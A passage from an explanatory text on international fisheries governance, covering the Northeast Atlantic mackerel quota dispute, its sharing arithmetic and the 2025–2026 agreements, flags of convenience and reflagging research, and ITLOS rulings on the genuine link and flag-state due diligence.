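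Few states could have done the same. Canada had patrol ships nearby and a port they could bring the trawler to in three days. The European Union was unlikely to start a naval conflict over turbot, and not all its members supported Spain. A small island state facing the fleet of a great power has none of these advantages, and most tuna boats fish much farther from any patrol base.

The seizure also carried a serious legal risk. It was hard to reconcile with flag-state jurisdiction, and Canada's decision to keep the matter out of court suggests it was not sure of winning. Flag-state jurisdiction also protects Canadian ships from foreign governments that write their own conservation laws. The Fish Stocks Agreement, which states adopted a few months later, offered a safer course. Its parties may board and inspect one another's fishing vessels on the high seas, but they must usually still leave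 punishment to the flag state.

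## Northeast Atlantic mackerel

NAFO's members had voted on shares of the turbot catch, so everyone could see how far the EU meant to exceed its share. For mackerel in the Northeast Atlantic, no division of the catch has bound all the fishing states since the stock spread into Icelandic waters around 2007. Six coastal parties have mackerel in their zones: the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. The last two are self-governing parts of Denmark that are outside the EU. Russia fishes the stock on the high seas.

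The coastal parties meet each autumn to discuss the total catch and how to share it, with advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES). The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), the regional fisheries management organisation to which all seven parties belong, then adopts rules for the international waters. In many years the parties accept the advised total and then set national quotas that add up to far more.

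### The stock moves north-west

Mackerel spawn in late winter and spring from the Bay of Biscay to the waters west of Scotland. In summer they swim north to feed, mainly in the Norwegian Sea. Scientists on a joint summer survey found them over about 1.3 million square kilometres in 2007 and at least 2.9 million in 2014. The water had warmed in areas that were once too cold for them, and the growing stock needed more food than its old feeding grounds offered. Researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributed.

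Iceland's mackerel catch rose from about 4,000 tonnes in 2006 to more than 110,000 in 2008. Greenland's rose from almost nothing in 2011 to about 78,000 tonnes in 2014. Both countries were new entrants with a legal claim, because the fish were now in their zones. The EU, Norway and the Faroes had been sharing the stock among themselves since 1999, and they did not treat Iceland as a full party to the talks until 2010.

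### Catch records and zonal attachment

The EU bases its claim mainly on historical catch. Its fleets fished mackerel for decades before the stock moved, and its ports and factories depend on the fish. Iceland, Norway and the Faroes have relied more on zonal attachment, the principle that a state's share of the catch should match the share of the stock found in its waters. Iceland also argued that the mackerel fattened in its zone and competed with local fish for food.

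A survey alone can't settle zonal attachment, because the answer depends on what the survey measures. Suppose a stock spends five months a year in A's waters, three in B's and four in C's. By time, the shares are 42%, 25% and 33%. C's waters are the summer feeding grounds, where the fish gain 70% of the weight they put on each year. If A and B insist on time and C insists on growth, their claims add up to 137%. A state with the spawning grounds could also claim a share on that basis, because the stock needs them to reproduce.

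The fish have also moved again. Since the late 2010s, summer surveys have found fewer mackerel around Iceland and hardly any off Greenland. If shares were based only on recent surveys, Iceland would now lose much of what it gained, so it has more reason than in 2010 to value its catch record.

Basing shares on catch records gives states an incentive to catch more while the talks go on. A state entitled to 10% of a 500,000-tonne total might take 15% instead. If a later settlement sets its share at 12.5%, halfway between the two, the state will have caught 25,000 extra tonnes in every year of the dispute and can catch 12,500 extra tonnes a year afterwards.

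### Sanctions, a partial deal and its end

Iceland set itself a quota of 130,000 tonnes for 2010. The Faroes, which had a share of roughly 5% under the old quota-sharing arrangement, left it and took 85,000 tonnes in 2010 and 150,000 in 2011. Scottish fishermen blocked a Faroese trawler from landing its mackerel at Peterhead, and years of talks produced no agreement.

In August 2013 the EU banned imports of herring and mackerel caught under Faroese control and closed its ports to the boats that fished for them. The immediate cause was that the Faroes had raised their herring quota from around 5% of the total to 17%, or about 105,000 tonnes. The EU included mackerel because crews catch the two species together. Denmark, an EU member, challenged the measures on behalf of the Faroes at the World Trade Organization and under the law of the sea. A year later the Faroes limited their herring quota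 to 40,000 tonnes, the EU lifted the measures, and Denmark dropped both cases.

In March 2014, while the import ban was still in force, the EU, Norway and the Faroes agreed on how to divide the mackerel catch. The EU received 49.3% of the total, Norway 22.5% and the Faroes 12.6%, and they set aside 15.6% for Iceland, Greenland and Russia. Iceland, which had been in the talks until shortly before, objected that the agreed total of 1.24 million tonnes was well above ICES's advice. The three signatories renewed their arrangement for 2018 with a total of about 816,000 tonnes and a management strategy meant to last until 2021, as FiskerForum's *Coastal States strike mackerel agreement* (2017) records.

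The reserve was too small for the states it was meant to cover. In 2019 it was about 102,000 tonnes, while Iceland alone set a quota of about 140,000.

The three-party arrangement ended in 2020, when Britain left the EU's common fisheries policy. Norway then raised its share to 35% for 2021 and the Faroes raised theirs to 19.6%, each an increase of just over half. Both cited the quantity of mackerel in their zones. Norwegian boats had also lost the right to fish in British waters, where mackerel are fat and valuable in autumn and winter. They regained it in 2023 under an agreement with the UK, according to Norway's fisheries directorate (Fiskeridirektoratet, 2025). In June 2024 the UK, Norway and the Faroes agreed on shares among themselves (IceNews, *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK*, 2024), but the EU did not join.

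The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which runs a private label for sustainable seafood that many European supermarkets look for, suspended its mackerel certificates in 2012 because the states had no common agreement. Several fleets regained their certificates in 2016, but all of them lost them again in March 2019 after an ICES assessment showed that the stock was shrinking. Two months later ICES corrected its method and raised its advised catch for that year from about 318,000 tonnes to 770,000, which gave the fishing industry a reason to distrust warnings about the stock. The mackerel fisheries did not regain the label, and Fishnews reports that every fishery for mackerel, herring and blue whiting in the region has now lost it because the states lack lasting agreements. It cites an MSC estimate that catches of the three stocks exceeded the advice by about 7.5 million tonnes in a decade.

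### The arithmetic of unilateral quotas

Suppose the parties accept a total T and claim shares of it that add up to S. If they catch what they claim, the catch is S × T, and it exceeds the total by

(S − 1) × T

Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* (2024) records that the six coastal parties agreed on a total catch of 576,958 tonnes for 2025. ICES (2025) expected a catch of 755,143 tonnes. Dividing the expected catch by the agreed total gives an S of about 1.31, so the fleets were on course to exceed the total by 31%, or about 178,000 tonnes. This is approximate because the expected catch also includes discards, Russian fishing and adjustments for quota carried over from 2024.

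To bring the catch back to the total, every party would have to cut its claim by 1 − 1/S, or 24%. If a party with a fifth of all the claims made this cut alone, the overshoot would fall only from 31% to about 25%.

Ministers could try to offset the overshoot by setting a lower total, about 441,000 tonnes in this example. That works only if the parties keep claiming the same percentages, and a smaller quota gives each of them a new reason to claim a larger percentage.

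ICCAT's members had raised the total bluefin quota above the scientific limit. With mackerel, each government can say that it supports the scientific limit, and the excess shows only when the national quotas are added up. In 2026 mackerel quotas were inflated in both ways, through a raised total and through national quotas that added up to more than that total.

### The December 2025 agreement

In autumn 2025 ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70% below its advice for 2025 and 77% below the catch it expected in 2025. It estimated the spawning stock at about 2.74 million tonnes, which was below the danger level. The danger level is the smallest spawning stock that scientists expect to produce a reasonable number of young, and ICES gives stricter advice when a stock falls below it.

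The EU proposed that NEAFC follow the advice. Most members refused, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025). On 15 December the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes instead. The table gives their shares before and after they exchanged quota among themselves, taken from the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), and the tonnages calculated from those shares. It also includes the quota Russia set on its own, for comparison.

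| | Share before exchanges | Share after exchanges | Quota for 2026 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 25.36% | 30.55% | 91,348 |
| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% | 78,939 |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% | 35,881 |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% | 31,396 |
| The four together | 79.45% | 79.45% | 237,563 |
| Russia | – | 22.59% | 67,548 |
| All five | – | 102.04% | 305,111 |

These five quotas together exceed the total, even without counting the EU or Greenland. The four parties had left 20.55% for everyone else, but the EU alone could claim roughly that much. If the UK's 27.83% under its trade agreement with the EU comes out of their old joint share of 49.3%, about 21.5% remains for the EU.

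Europêche, the EU fishing industry's association, called the deal a reward for years of inflated quotas (Baird Maritime, *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*). That fairly describes one effect, since Norway and the Faroes had raised their shares unilaterally before they settled for less. Europêche also argues that the EU is the only coastal state that never departed from the last sharing arrangement, but the EU had less reason to do so because that arrangement gave it the largest share. At first the EU followed scientific advice more closely than the others did, setting a provisional total of 156,921 tonnes for the first half of 2026, or 90% of the advised catch. Ireland bore much of the cut.

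The four signatories also had arguments for their deal. They had at least stopped increasing their claims against one another, and their total was 48% below the 2025 total. They described the deal as an interim response to the stock's decline and offered to keep negotiating with the EU and Greenland. They will apply it through 2028, after which any of them can leave with a year's notice.

Their defence of the 299,010 tonnes is weaker. The Faroese government said the figure followed ICES's "Fmsy principle", a rate of fishing that should give the largest catch over the long run. But as WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* points out, ICES's actual advice was far lower. The four seem to have used the ordinary rate and left out the extra caution that ICES applies when the stock is below the danger level.

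They also relaxed a safeguard that they had proposed themselves. An annex to the agreement asks ICES to test a long-term strategy, a formula of the kind that ICCAT now uses for bluefin. When the spawning stock is below a chosen trigger, the formula would lower the fishing rate in proportion:

fishing rate = target rate × (spawning stock / trigger)

With a trigger of 4 million tonnes and a stock of 3.2 million, for instance, the rate would be 80% of the target. Below the trigger, parties would also lose the right to carry quota into the next year or borrow from the next year's quota. The 2025 stock was below every trigger they proposed to test, the lowest of which was 3 million tonnes, but the agreement for 2026 allowed each party to carry over or borrow up to 10%. In the annex, the parties also ask ICES what would happen if catches were consistently 10, 20 or 30% above the advice, which suggests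 that they do not expect to solve the sharing problem soon.

Further talks chaired by the EU on 5 and 6 March 2026 also failed. The Brussels Times' *North Atlantic mackerel talks stall as overfishing fears clash with diplomacy* reports the EU's complaint that several parties had promised "constructive flexibility" and then showed none.

Havforskningsinstituttet, Norway's marine research institute, expected a total catch of about 400,000 tonnes in 2026 (*Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027*, 2026). That is 1.34 times the four parties' total and 2.3 times what ICES had advised, since the parties' total was already 1.71 times the advice. It would still be only about half the 2025 catch. Are Salthaug, the institute's mackerel scientist, called this a powerful cut and credited it, along with a fair number of two-year-old fish, with keeping the stock above the danger level.

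### The limits on Russian fishing

Russia's 2026 quota gave it almost five times the share it had held in 2004. In June, on a proposal from the EU, all the other NEAFC members voted to limit Russian catches in international waters to 1,495 tonnes, half a percent of 299,010 tonnes. The measure also forbids the other members' vessels to refuel Russian boats that exceed the limit or to take fish from them at sea. It took effect on 28 August 2026 despite Russia's objection. The EU, the UK and Iceland also decided to refuse such boats entry to their ports, according to PerishableNews' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that the EU had applied the rules since 3 July and turned vessels away that summer.

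NEAFC can't arrest a Russian crew for exceeding the limit, and Russia's objection means the limit doesn't legally bind it. The other members can only make the fishing less convenient. Norway and the Faroes have not adopted the general port refusal, and Russian boats can carry their catch home or transfer it to other Russian ships. The European Commission counts more than 100 improperly monitored transfers at sea by Russian vessels each year. The limit also came late for 2026, because much of the high-seas fishing takes place in summer.

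Russia blames the overfishing on the rival claims of all the fishing states. Kirill Kolonchin, who leads its delegation, told NEAFC in November that one party was trying to turn the body's decisions into political pressure (Fishnews' *НЕАФК обсудит стратегии на 2027 год* (2026)). The figures support part of Russia's account. If Russia caught its whole quota in 2026, the other fleets would still take about 332,000 tonnes, nearly twice the advised catch, and Russia would account for only about 30% of the total catch above the advised level. The Commission's claim that the stock is in danger "particularly" because of Russia is therefore hard to defend.

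A limit of 0.5% is also severe, since Russia's share in 2004 was around nine times as large. The Commission itself presents the measure as a complement to its economic sanctions against Russia. But few mackerel normally enter Russia's zone, so Russia cannot argue from zonal attachment as Iceland and Norway do. Russia also raised its quota while the stock was below the danger level, which worsened an already bad overshoot.

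### A total without shares for 2027

In September 2026 ICES advised a catch of up to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. It now estimated the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the danger level, so the strictest part of its rule no longer applied. British fishermen and processors welcomed the new figure, which was double the previous advice (Strong 2026, in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reported it as a cut of 11%, because it was lower than the catch expected in 2026. Salthaug warned that even if the fleets keep to the advice, the stock has a 33% chance of falling below the danger level in 2028.

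The six coastal parties met in London from 20 to 22 October and agreed on a total mackerel catch of 352,938 tonnes. They did not agree on shares, but promised to resume those talks as soon as possible. A week earlier, they had also agreed on totals but not shares for blue whiting and herring, and had added that a party's national quota did not mean that the others recognised it (Fishnews). In November NEAFC adopted the mackerel total by majority, along with a limit of 1,765 tonnes for Russia, again 0.5% of the total (Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*). By early December the parties had still not agreed on shares.

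The four parties' own agreement still entitles them to 79.45% of the 2027 total, which leaves about 72,500 tonnes for the EU and Greenland. Under the old division, the EU could claim 21.5%, or about 75,900 tonnes. The gap is small enough that a settlement between the EU and the four looks possible, though Greenland's claim would widen it.

### Could another way of sharing end the dispute?

One proposal is to adjust quota shares automatically after each survey, so that the parties need not renegotiate each time the fish move. The adjustment could be gradual. If a state's new share were 80% of its old share plus 20% of its share in the latest survey, a state with 12.5% of the quota and a steady 5% of the fish would go to 11% in the first year and 9.8% in the second. Boat owners would have time to adapt, and one unusual survey would have little effect. The four parties that signed in December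 2025 already want an annual report on where the mackerel are.

But everyone can see which way the fish are moving, so some government would have to accept a formula that it expects to lose from. The parties would also have to choose whether to base it on the summer survey, the spawning grounds or an average over the year, which would reopen the original dispute. Such a rule would probably have been easier to adopt before 2007, when nobody knew whose waters the stock would enter next.

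Access swaps have worked better so far. In the December agreement, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes transferred a combined 5.19 percentage points of quota to the UK, or about 15,500 tonnes in 2026. The bilateral arrangements behind these transfers cover access to fishing zones. Access to British waters is valuable because a Norwegian crew that can follow the mackerel there may earn more from a smaller quota. Both sides can gain without a larger catch, which is rare in this dispute. The EU objects that some parties traded quota they should never have claimed, and a swap does nothing for a state left outside it.

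Side payments can also take the form of other fish. The Faroes and Russia exchange quotas every year, and for 2027 Russia gets 4,959 tonnes of mackerel, plus herring and blue whiting, while Faroese boats may catch 7,300 tonnes of cod in Russian waters, according to Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027* (2026). The mackerel alone is almost three times the limit that NEAFC set for Russia, so a bilateral deal can conflict with a multilateral one. Among the coastal parties, a joint settlement for mackerel, herring and blue whiting could let each party concede on the stock it needs least. It would also be harder to negotiate, because a dispute over one species could delay agreement on all three.

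The EU industry wants trade measures, arguing that the EU is the main market for the other states' seafood. The EU's 2013 restrictions on the Faroes had mixed results. The Faroes cut their herring quota after a year of restrictions, but they also got more than twice their old share in the mackerel deal signed during that year. Norway and Iceland also supply more seafood than the Faroes, and European factories process much of what those two countries sell. An import ban would hurt those factories and could lead to another trade dispute.

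Private buyers can act without a treaty. *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* (Sturgeon, 2026) reported that European supermarkets were pressing the industry for a lasting solution in October 2026. A buyers' group of 58 companies has also asked all seven parties for a full sharing agreement. But their leverage is flawed because when the MSC withdraws its label from the whole stock, a fleet that kept to a fair share loses the label along with the fleets that did not, and no single government can regain it by fishing less.

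## Flags of convenience

Russia exempted its mackerel boats from NEAFC's limit by objecting to it. A shipowner can escape a limit without his government's help by changing his ship's flag.

A fisheries treaty applies to a ship only because the flag state writes the treaty's rules into national law and enforces them on board. When an owner moves a ship to another state's register, the first state's law no longer applies to it. If the new flag state never joined the regional fisheries management organisation (RFMO), the RFMO's rules no longer apply either. If the new state joined but seldom checks its ships, the rules still apply, but breaking them carries little risk.

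A ship flies a flag of convenience when its owner registers it in a state with which the owner has little connection, often because that state's rules or oversight are weak. States that accept foreign-owned ships run open registries, which more than 70% of the world's merchant fleet uses. Many of these states supervise their ships properly, so a foreign flag alone is poor evidence of wrongdoing.

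An invented example shows why the owner of a fishing boat might switch to a flag of convenience. A longliner has a quota of 400 tonnes but could catch 1,000, and each tonne earns $1,500 more than it costs to catch, so the 600 tonnes above the quota are worth $900,000 a year. If a flag that frees the ship from the quota costs $50,000 a year and the ship would cost $2 million to replace, the owner gains by switching unless the yearly chance of losing the ship is above 42.5%. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* notes that companies combine such flags with landings in ports that have low fees and lax inspections.

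### The papers of one tuna vessel

The *Txori Berri*, part of the western Indian Ocean tuna fleet, flew the flag of Oman in April 2026. Its registered owner was Inpesca Fishing Limited, a company in Belize, according to the shipping data service Lloyd's List. Its beneficial owner, meaning whoever controls the vessel and receives the profit, was the Inpesca group in Spain, according to *Europe's Hidden Tuna Empire* (2026), which the London charity Blue Marine Foundation prepared with the investigations firm Kroll.

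Even those facts were hard to establish. Inpesca's website lists the vessel in the fleet of another company, Tuna Development, in Oman. The group's 2024 accounts place Inpesca Fishing in Jersey, where a company of that name began in 1981, but Jersey's register records that it moved overseas on 26 February 2019. A company of the same name appeared in Belize's register that day and is now listed there as discontinued. None of this is evidence that the vessel or its owners broke a law. But an official trying to learn who is responsible for the ship would have to search the records of several countries before reaching the parent company in Spain.

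If the owner moved the *Txori Berri* to Tanzania's register, the same crew could go on fishing the same waters for the same parent company, but the ship would come under Tanzanian law and its catch would count against Tanzania's limit. The ship might also get a new name and radio call sign, but it would keep its ship number, 9006033, until it was scrapped.

Jenn Van Osdel, a data scientist, explains in Global Fishing Watch's *New Fusion of Global Datasets Advances Understanding of Vessel Identity and Activity* that operators who fish illegally can also switch flags and keep working while under sanction or investigation.

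### How often fishing vessels change flag

Van Osdel co-wrote the first large study of the practice, published in 2023 with Jaeyoon Park as lead author. The researchers collected names, call signs, sizes, owners and fishing permits for about 200,000 vessels from more than 40 public registries. They also used more than 100 billion positions from the automatic identification system (AIS), a transponder that ships carry to avoid collisions. A matching program compared the name and call sign that each ship broadcast with those in the registries, allowing for differences in spelling. This let the team follow some 35,000 fishing and support vessels over a decade and see when and where each one changed its flag.

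Dialogue Earth's *Study sheds light on murky world of reflagging* reports that only 3% of the fishing vessels had changed flags, compared with 28% of support vessels, which carry fuel to the fleet and bring its catch ashore. The higher rate among support vessels is a serious problem for anyone trying to trace fish, because one such ship may carry the catch of many boats.

Reflagging involved 116 states, but a fifth of those states accounted for about 80% of the changes. Global Fishing Watch's *Scientific study fuses multiple data sources to advance global understanding* lists Las Palmas, Busan, Zhoushan and Kaohsiung as the busiest ports for reflagging. Ships often changed flags in a third country without ever visiting either flag state. Fleets in which reflagging was common were more than five times as likely to consist of foreign-owned vessels.

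The study also found that vessels without a public authorisation, or in areas that no RFMO regulates, did close to 20% of fishing on the high seas. Some of this fishing may have been legal, because a boat may hold a permit that its government never published, and outside the RFMOs' areas there may be no international rule to break. The true share could be higher, since crews can switch off their transponders or broadcast a false identity, and few boats under 24 metres carry a transponder.

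Reflagging in port may also have an innocent explanation. Dyhia Belhabib, a fisheries researcher not involved in the study, told ADF Magazine that owners may be using a loophole for administrative advantage rather than trying to evade pursuers (*New Study Tracks Foreign Ownership of Fishing Vessels*, 2023). The low figure for fishing vessels supports her caution. Most owners keep one flag for years, and many who change it have simply sold the ship.

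A vessel's flag is still useful to inspectors. In *Revealing global risks of labor abuse and illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing*, it was the strongest predictor of the risk of illegal fishing linked to a port. This is a correlation, and flag states with lax oversight may attract bad operators as much as they create them.

### What the "genuine link" requires

Three articles of UNCLOS govern a ship's nationality. Article 91 lets every state set its own conditions for granting its flag, but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Article 92 allows a ship only one flag at a time and puts it under that state's exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas, except where treaties provide otherwise. Article 94 requires the flag state to control the ship effectively in administrative, technical and social matters.

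The convention never defines the link. Tomas Heidar, president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, traces its history in his speech *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* (Heidar, 2026). In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission proposed the link as a test "for purposes of recognition" of a ship's nationality by other states, which could then have refused to recognise a flag if the link was missing. The states that met in Geneva in 1958 kept the words "genuine link" but dropped the part about recognition, and the 1982 convention did the same.

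In *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had to decide what follows if a ship lacks the "genuine link" to its flag state that Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires. Guinea had arrested a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and argued that it need not recognise the ship's nationality because the link was missing. The judges found no answer in Article 91 or the articles around it, so they turned to the drafting history. They concluded that the requirement serves to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that it gives other states no ground for challenging a registration.

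Guinea-Bissau made a similar argument against Panama in *M/V Virginia G*, decided in 2014. The tribunal again refused to treat the link as a condition for granting a flag, and read it instead as a duty to control a ship once the state has registered it.

This makes the link nearly useless as a barrier to registration. A ministry can register a trawler whose owner it has never met. If another government doubts the ministry's control over the trawler, it can report the matter to the flag state, which must investigate, but it can't treat the trawler as a ship without nationality. The rule also protects honest shipping, because otherwise any coastal state in a dispute with a foreign ship could declare the flag invalid and seize the ship.

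Heidar argues that critics read too much into the two judgments. In both cases, a state had decided on its own to disregard a ship's flag. Nobody has yet asked the tribunal what follows when a flag state cannot or will not control a ship it has registered, and he regards that question as open.

### Liability for failing to control a ship

In 2015 the tribunal issued an advisory opinion on a flag state's duties when its ships fish illegally in another state's waters, at the request of the Sub-Regional Fisheries Commission, a group of West African states. UNCLOS doesn't deal with the question directly, and the coastal state has the main responsibility for policing its own zone. But the judges held that the flag state's duty under Article 94 to control its ships also covers fishing.

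The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described the flag state's duty as one of due diligence. The state must do its utmost to prevent illegal fishing by its ships, but it does not have to guarantee that none will occur. It has to forbid such fishing in its own law, monitor its ships, enforce that law, and investigate when a coastal state reports a violation.

Suppose a trawler illegally catches 300 tonnes of fish off the coast of Senegal. If its flag state had banned unlicensed fishing, tracked the ship by satellite, investigated Senegal's complaint and fined the owner, it would probably owe Senegal nothing for the lost fish. If the state had never tracked the ship or answered the complaint, it could be liable for its own failure. In either case, the owner's conduct would not count as the state's.

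The standard of due diligence can rise over time. Judge Paik argued in a separate opinion that judges should interpret due diligence in light of later fisheries agreements and generally accepted practice. If most registries began checking a ship's past before accepting it, a registry that never did would find it harder to claim it had done its utmost.

States have rarely brought claims on this basis, mostly for practical reasons. A claimant must show what the flag state failed to do, but the flag state holds the licences, tracking data and inspection reports. Losses on the high seas are also shared among many states. If an illegal boat takes $3 million worth of tuna from a stock in which a state holds a tenth of the quota, that state has lost about $300,000, and a lawsuit may well cost more. A lawsuit can also take years, as Spain's did over the *Estai*. Governments with distant-water fleets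 have another reason not to sue, since a strict ruling would also apply to their own ships. The duty is probably more useful as a standard to cite in complaints than as a way to get compensation.

### Forged flags and the case for a stricter link

Some lawyers now argue that foreign ownership was always the wrong thing to worry about. Liberia and the Marshall Islands run large open registries for foreign-owned ships, use specialist firms to inspect them and can remove bad ships from the register. These lawyers see the real problem now as registries that knowingly shelter rogue ships, and flags that no state granted.

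The second problem, ships flying false flags, is growing. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had identified 587 such ships by late November 2026, up from 529 in April, according to *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026). Fraudsters set up convincing websites, pose as a country's maritime authority and sell forged certificates. Some ships have claimed flags of countries that have no international register. Others keep flying a flag after their registration has ended.

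Fraudulent ship registration first came before the IMO's Legal Committee partly because of fishing, though much of the recent concern is about tankers that evade sanctions on Russian oil. In 2017 the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the committee that about 73 vessels were misusing its flag and that illegal fishing was harming its economy, according to IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*.

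A forged flag gives a ship less protection than a real one issued by a careless state. A ship without a valid registration is stateless, and Article 110 of UNCLOS allows a warship to board a ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is stateless. On 1 December 2026, an EU naval force used this right to inspect the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it had no nationality. If a state had registered the ship, even carelessly, the force could not have relied on statelessness as grounds for boarding it.

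That difference is the best argument of those who want a stricter link between ships and their flag states, since forgery can't explain what genuine but badly run registries allow. Heidar reports the criticism that the tribunal's reading implicitly supports flags of convenience and lets ships register with states that can't or won't control them. In *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*, Chambers quotes David Heindel of the International Transport Workers' Federation, who says the ability to change identities and manipulate registries "is built into the business model". Heindel blames shipowners who profit from secrecy and flag states that profit from leniency.

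Governments have already had the chance to agree on a stricter link between ships and their flag states, and most declined. A 1986 UN convention set standards for the ownership and management of registered ships. It needed 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage to take effect, and by March 2020 only 15 had joined.

The IMO has taken a more modest course. In April 2026 its Legal Committee approved guidelines for ship registries, a year before its target date. They cover how to verify applications, keep accurate ownership records and oversee registration, as Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags* describes. The working group included the company that runs Liberia's registry, according to LISCR's *LEG 113 Meeting Summary* (2026). Support from large open registries should help the guidelines spread. But they are voluntary, and a registry that earns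 its fees by asking few questions has little reason to follow them. The 11% rise in false flags since April is not yet good evidence of whether the guidelines work, because seven months is a short time and states may also be reporting more cases.

### European tuna vessels under coastal flags

In the Indian Ocean, reflagging is lawful but can still weaken a catch limit. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) counts a catch against the state whose flag the vessel flies. Blue Marine Foundation looked instead at ownership and found that European companies owned 54 purse seiners and their supply vessels. Only half of the 54 flew the flag of Spain, France or Italy. At least 17 flew the flag of Seychelles, and the others were flagged to Mauritius, Tanzania, Oman and Kenya.

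More than 20 companies were registered as owners, but seven European groups controlled about 90% of the vessels. European companies owned every purse seiner in the Seychellois, Mauritian and Tanzanian fleets. EU-flagged vessels have taken 16 to 21% of the region's tropical tuna in the 2020s. Over the past decade, the European-owned fleet under all flags took about a third, or more than 355,000 tonnes a year.

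Cutting one flag's catch limit gives companies a reason to move boats to another flag. Suppose a company has five boats under the Spanish flag, with 10,000 tonnes of yellowfin quota between them. A cut of 21%, the reduction the EU accepted for its own flag, leaves 7,900 tonnes. The company then moves one boat to the flag of a coastal state that has 2,000 tonnes to spare. If Spain lets the company keep its whole allocation, the four remaining boats catch 7,900 tonnes and the fifth catches 2,000, so the company loses 1% of its catch instead of 21%.

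Nobody has exceeded a limit. If the coastal state's own boats would have caught the 2,000 tonnes anyway, the stock is no worse off, but if they would have left the fish in the sea, the move undoes most of the cut. Glen Holmes of the Pew Charitable Trusts told the Associated Press in May 2026 that the new limits may be pushing European companies towards other countries' quotas. That is plausible, but although the move to Oman and Kenya is recent, Spanish companies used the Seychelles flag long before the cuts.

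The industry did not dispute the size of the fleet. Anne-France Mattlet, who speaks for Europêche's tuna group, said the companies pay taxes and licence fees in the coastal states, invest in infrastructure and land fish at local ports and canneries. If so, these are only partly flags of convenience in the usual sense, because the owners do business in the country. The European Commission replied that changing a flag is a private business decision and that the EU does not represent vessels under other flags. That is legally correct, but it also means that the EU can report a cut for its own flag while companies based in the EU make up for it under other flags.

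Blue Marine Foundation says the European-owned catch rose from just over 220,000 tonnes in 1996 to more than 340,000 in 2024, an increase of about 55%. In reply to an earlier report from the charity, Europêche said the purse seine fleet had reduced its catches by more than 20% since 2014. Both claims may be true, since they start in different years and may not count the same boats. The 2024 catch also appears to be below the average of the past ten years, which fits the industry's claim that it has cut back recently.

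IOTC members can also exempt themselves from a measure by objecting to it, much as NAFO's could. When the commission adopted new yellowfin limits in 2021, several members, including India, Indonesia and Oman, objected and stayed under older rules. A boat that then moved from Spain's register to Oman's would have escaped the new limit without breaking it. In 2023 the EU objected too, to a closure for purse seine fishing gear that Indonesia had proposed and 15 other countries had supported. Each side exempted itself from the rules that would have cost its own fleet most, which weakens its position when it criticizes the other for using loopholes.

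### How to hold on to the owner

Most proposed remedies try to attach a duty to something that the owner can't change as cheaply as a flag.

Ownership disclosure comes first, because other measures depend on it. The campaign group Oceana wants EU countries to collect and publish the ownership of their fishing fleets, and says that including vessels under other flags doubles the European fleet. Blue Marine Foundation found that the IOTC's ownership records were often missing or wrong. A registry that asks only for the registered owner's name will get the name of a company in Belize or Curaçao, so registries have to ask who controls the ship and penalise false answers.

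Disclosure alone would not reduce the catch in the Indian Ocean, where the reflagging is legal. The IOTC could also count each catch against the beneficial owner's country. That would remove the gain from changing flags, but it would also stop a coastal state from building up a fishery with foreign boats and money, so coastal states would have good reason to vote against it. Companies could also respond by selling part of a vessel to a local partner, and the commission would have to decide who counted as the owner.

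States can also punish their own nationals for what they do under a foreign flag. EU law, for example, forbids Europeans to profit from illegal fishing. Such penalties seem the most promising remedy against real offenders, because a parent company in Spain has offices and bank accounts that a Spanish court can reach. But they require proof of an illegal catch, which may depend on the records of a flag state that never monitored the ship, and a government willing to prosecute an employer in one of its own ports.

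A permanent ship number makes such a case easier to build. The IMO introduced its seven-digit numbers in 1987, and each one stays with a hull through every change of name, flag and owner. No global rule requires all fishing vessels to have one, so requirements come from individual flag states, coastal states, RFMOs and companies. Merchant ships must also keep a running record of their flags, owners and managers, under a safety convention that largely exempts fishing vessels. Requiring both the number and the record for large fishing vessels would be cheap compared with patrolling an ocean. But the number doesn't identify who profits from the ship, and fraudsters have obtained genuine numbers with forged papers.

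A registry that checked an applicant's number, past flags and open investigations could turn away an owner who was trying to escape a penalty. But the owner can apply to the next registry, and the strict one loses the fee. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* found that toothfish poachers changed which flag states they used as enforcement grew. *Threats of Longline Fishing to Global Albatross Diversity* lists two blunter options: closing open registries to fishing vessels, and having RFMOs refuse to authorise vessels that fly flags of convenience. The second doesn't depend on the flag state's cooperation, but it would also shut out foreign-owned boats that follow the rules. An owner who never meant to ask for authorisation would be unaffected until he tried to land his fish.

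## Patagonian toothfish and port controls

A shipowner can quickly change his ship's flag, but he still has to land the fish and find a buyer. From the late 1990s, governments used this need against ships that poached Patagonian toothfish in the Southern Ocean around Antarctica. Toothfish are large deep-water fish that restaurants often sell as Chilean sea bass. The estimated illegal catch fell by more than 90%, and a worldwide treaty later covered port controls.

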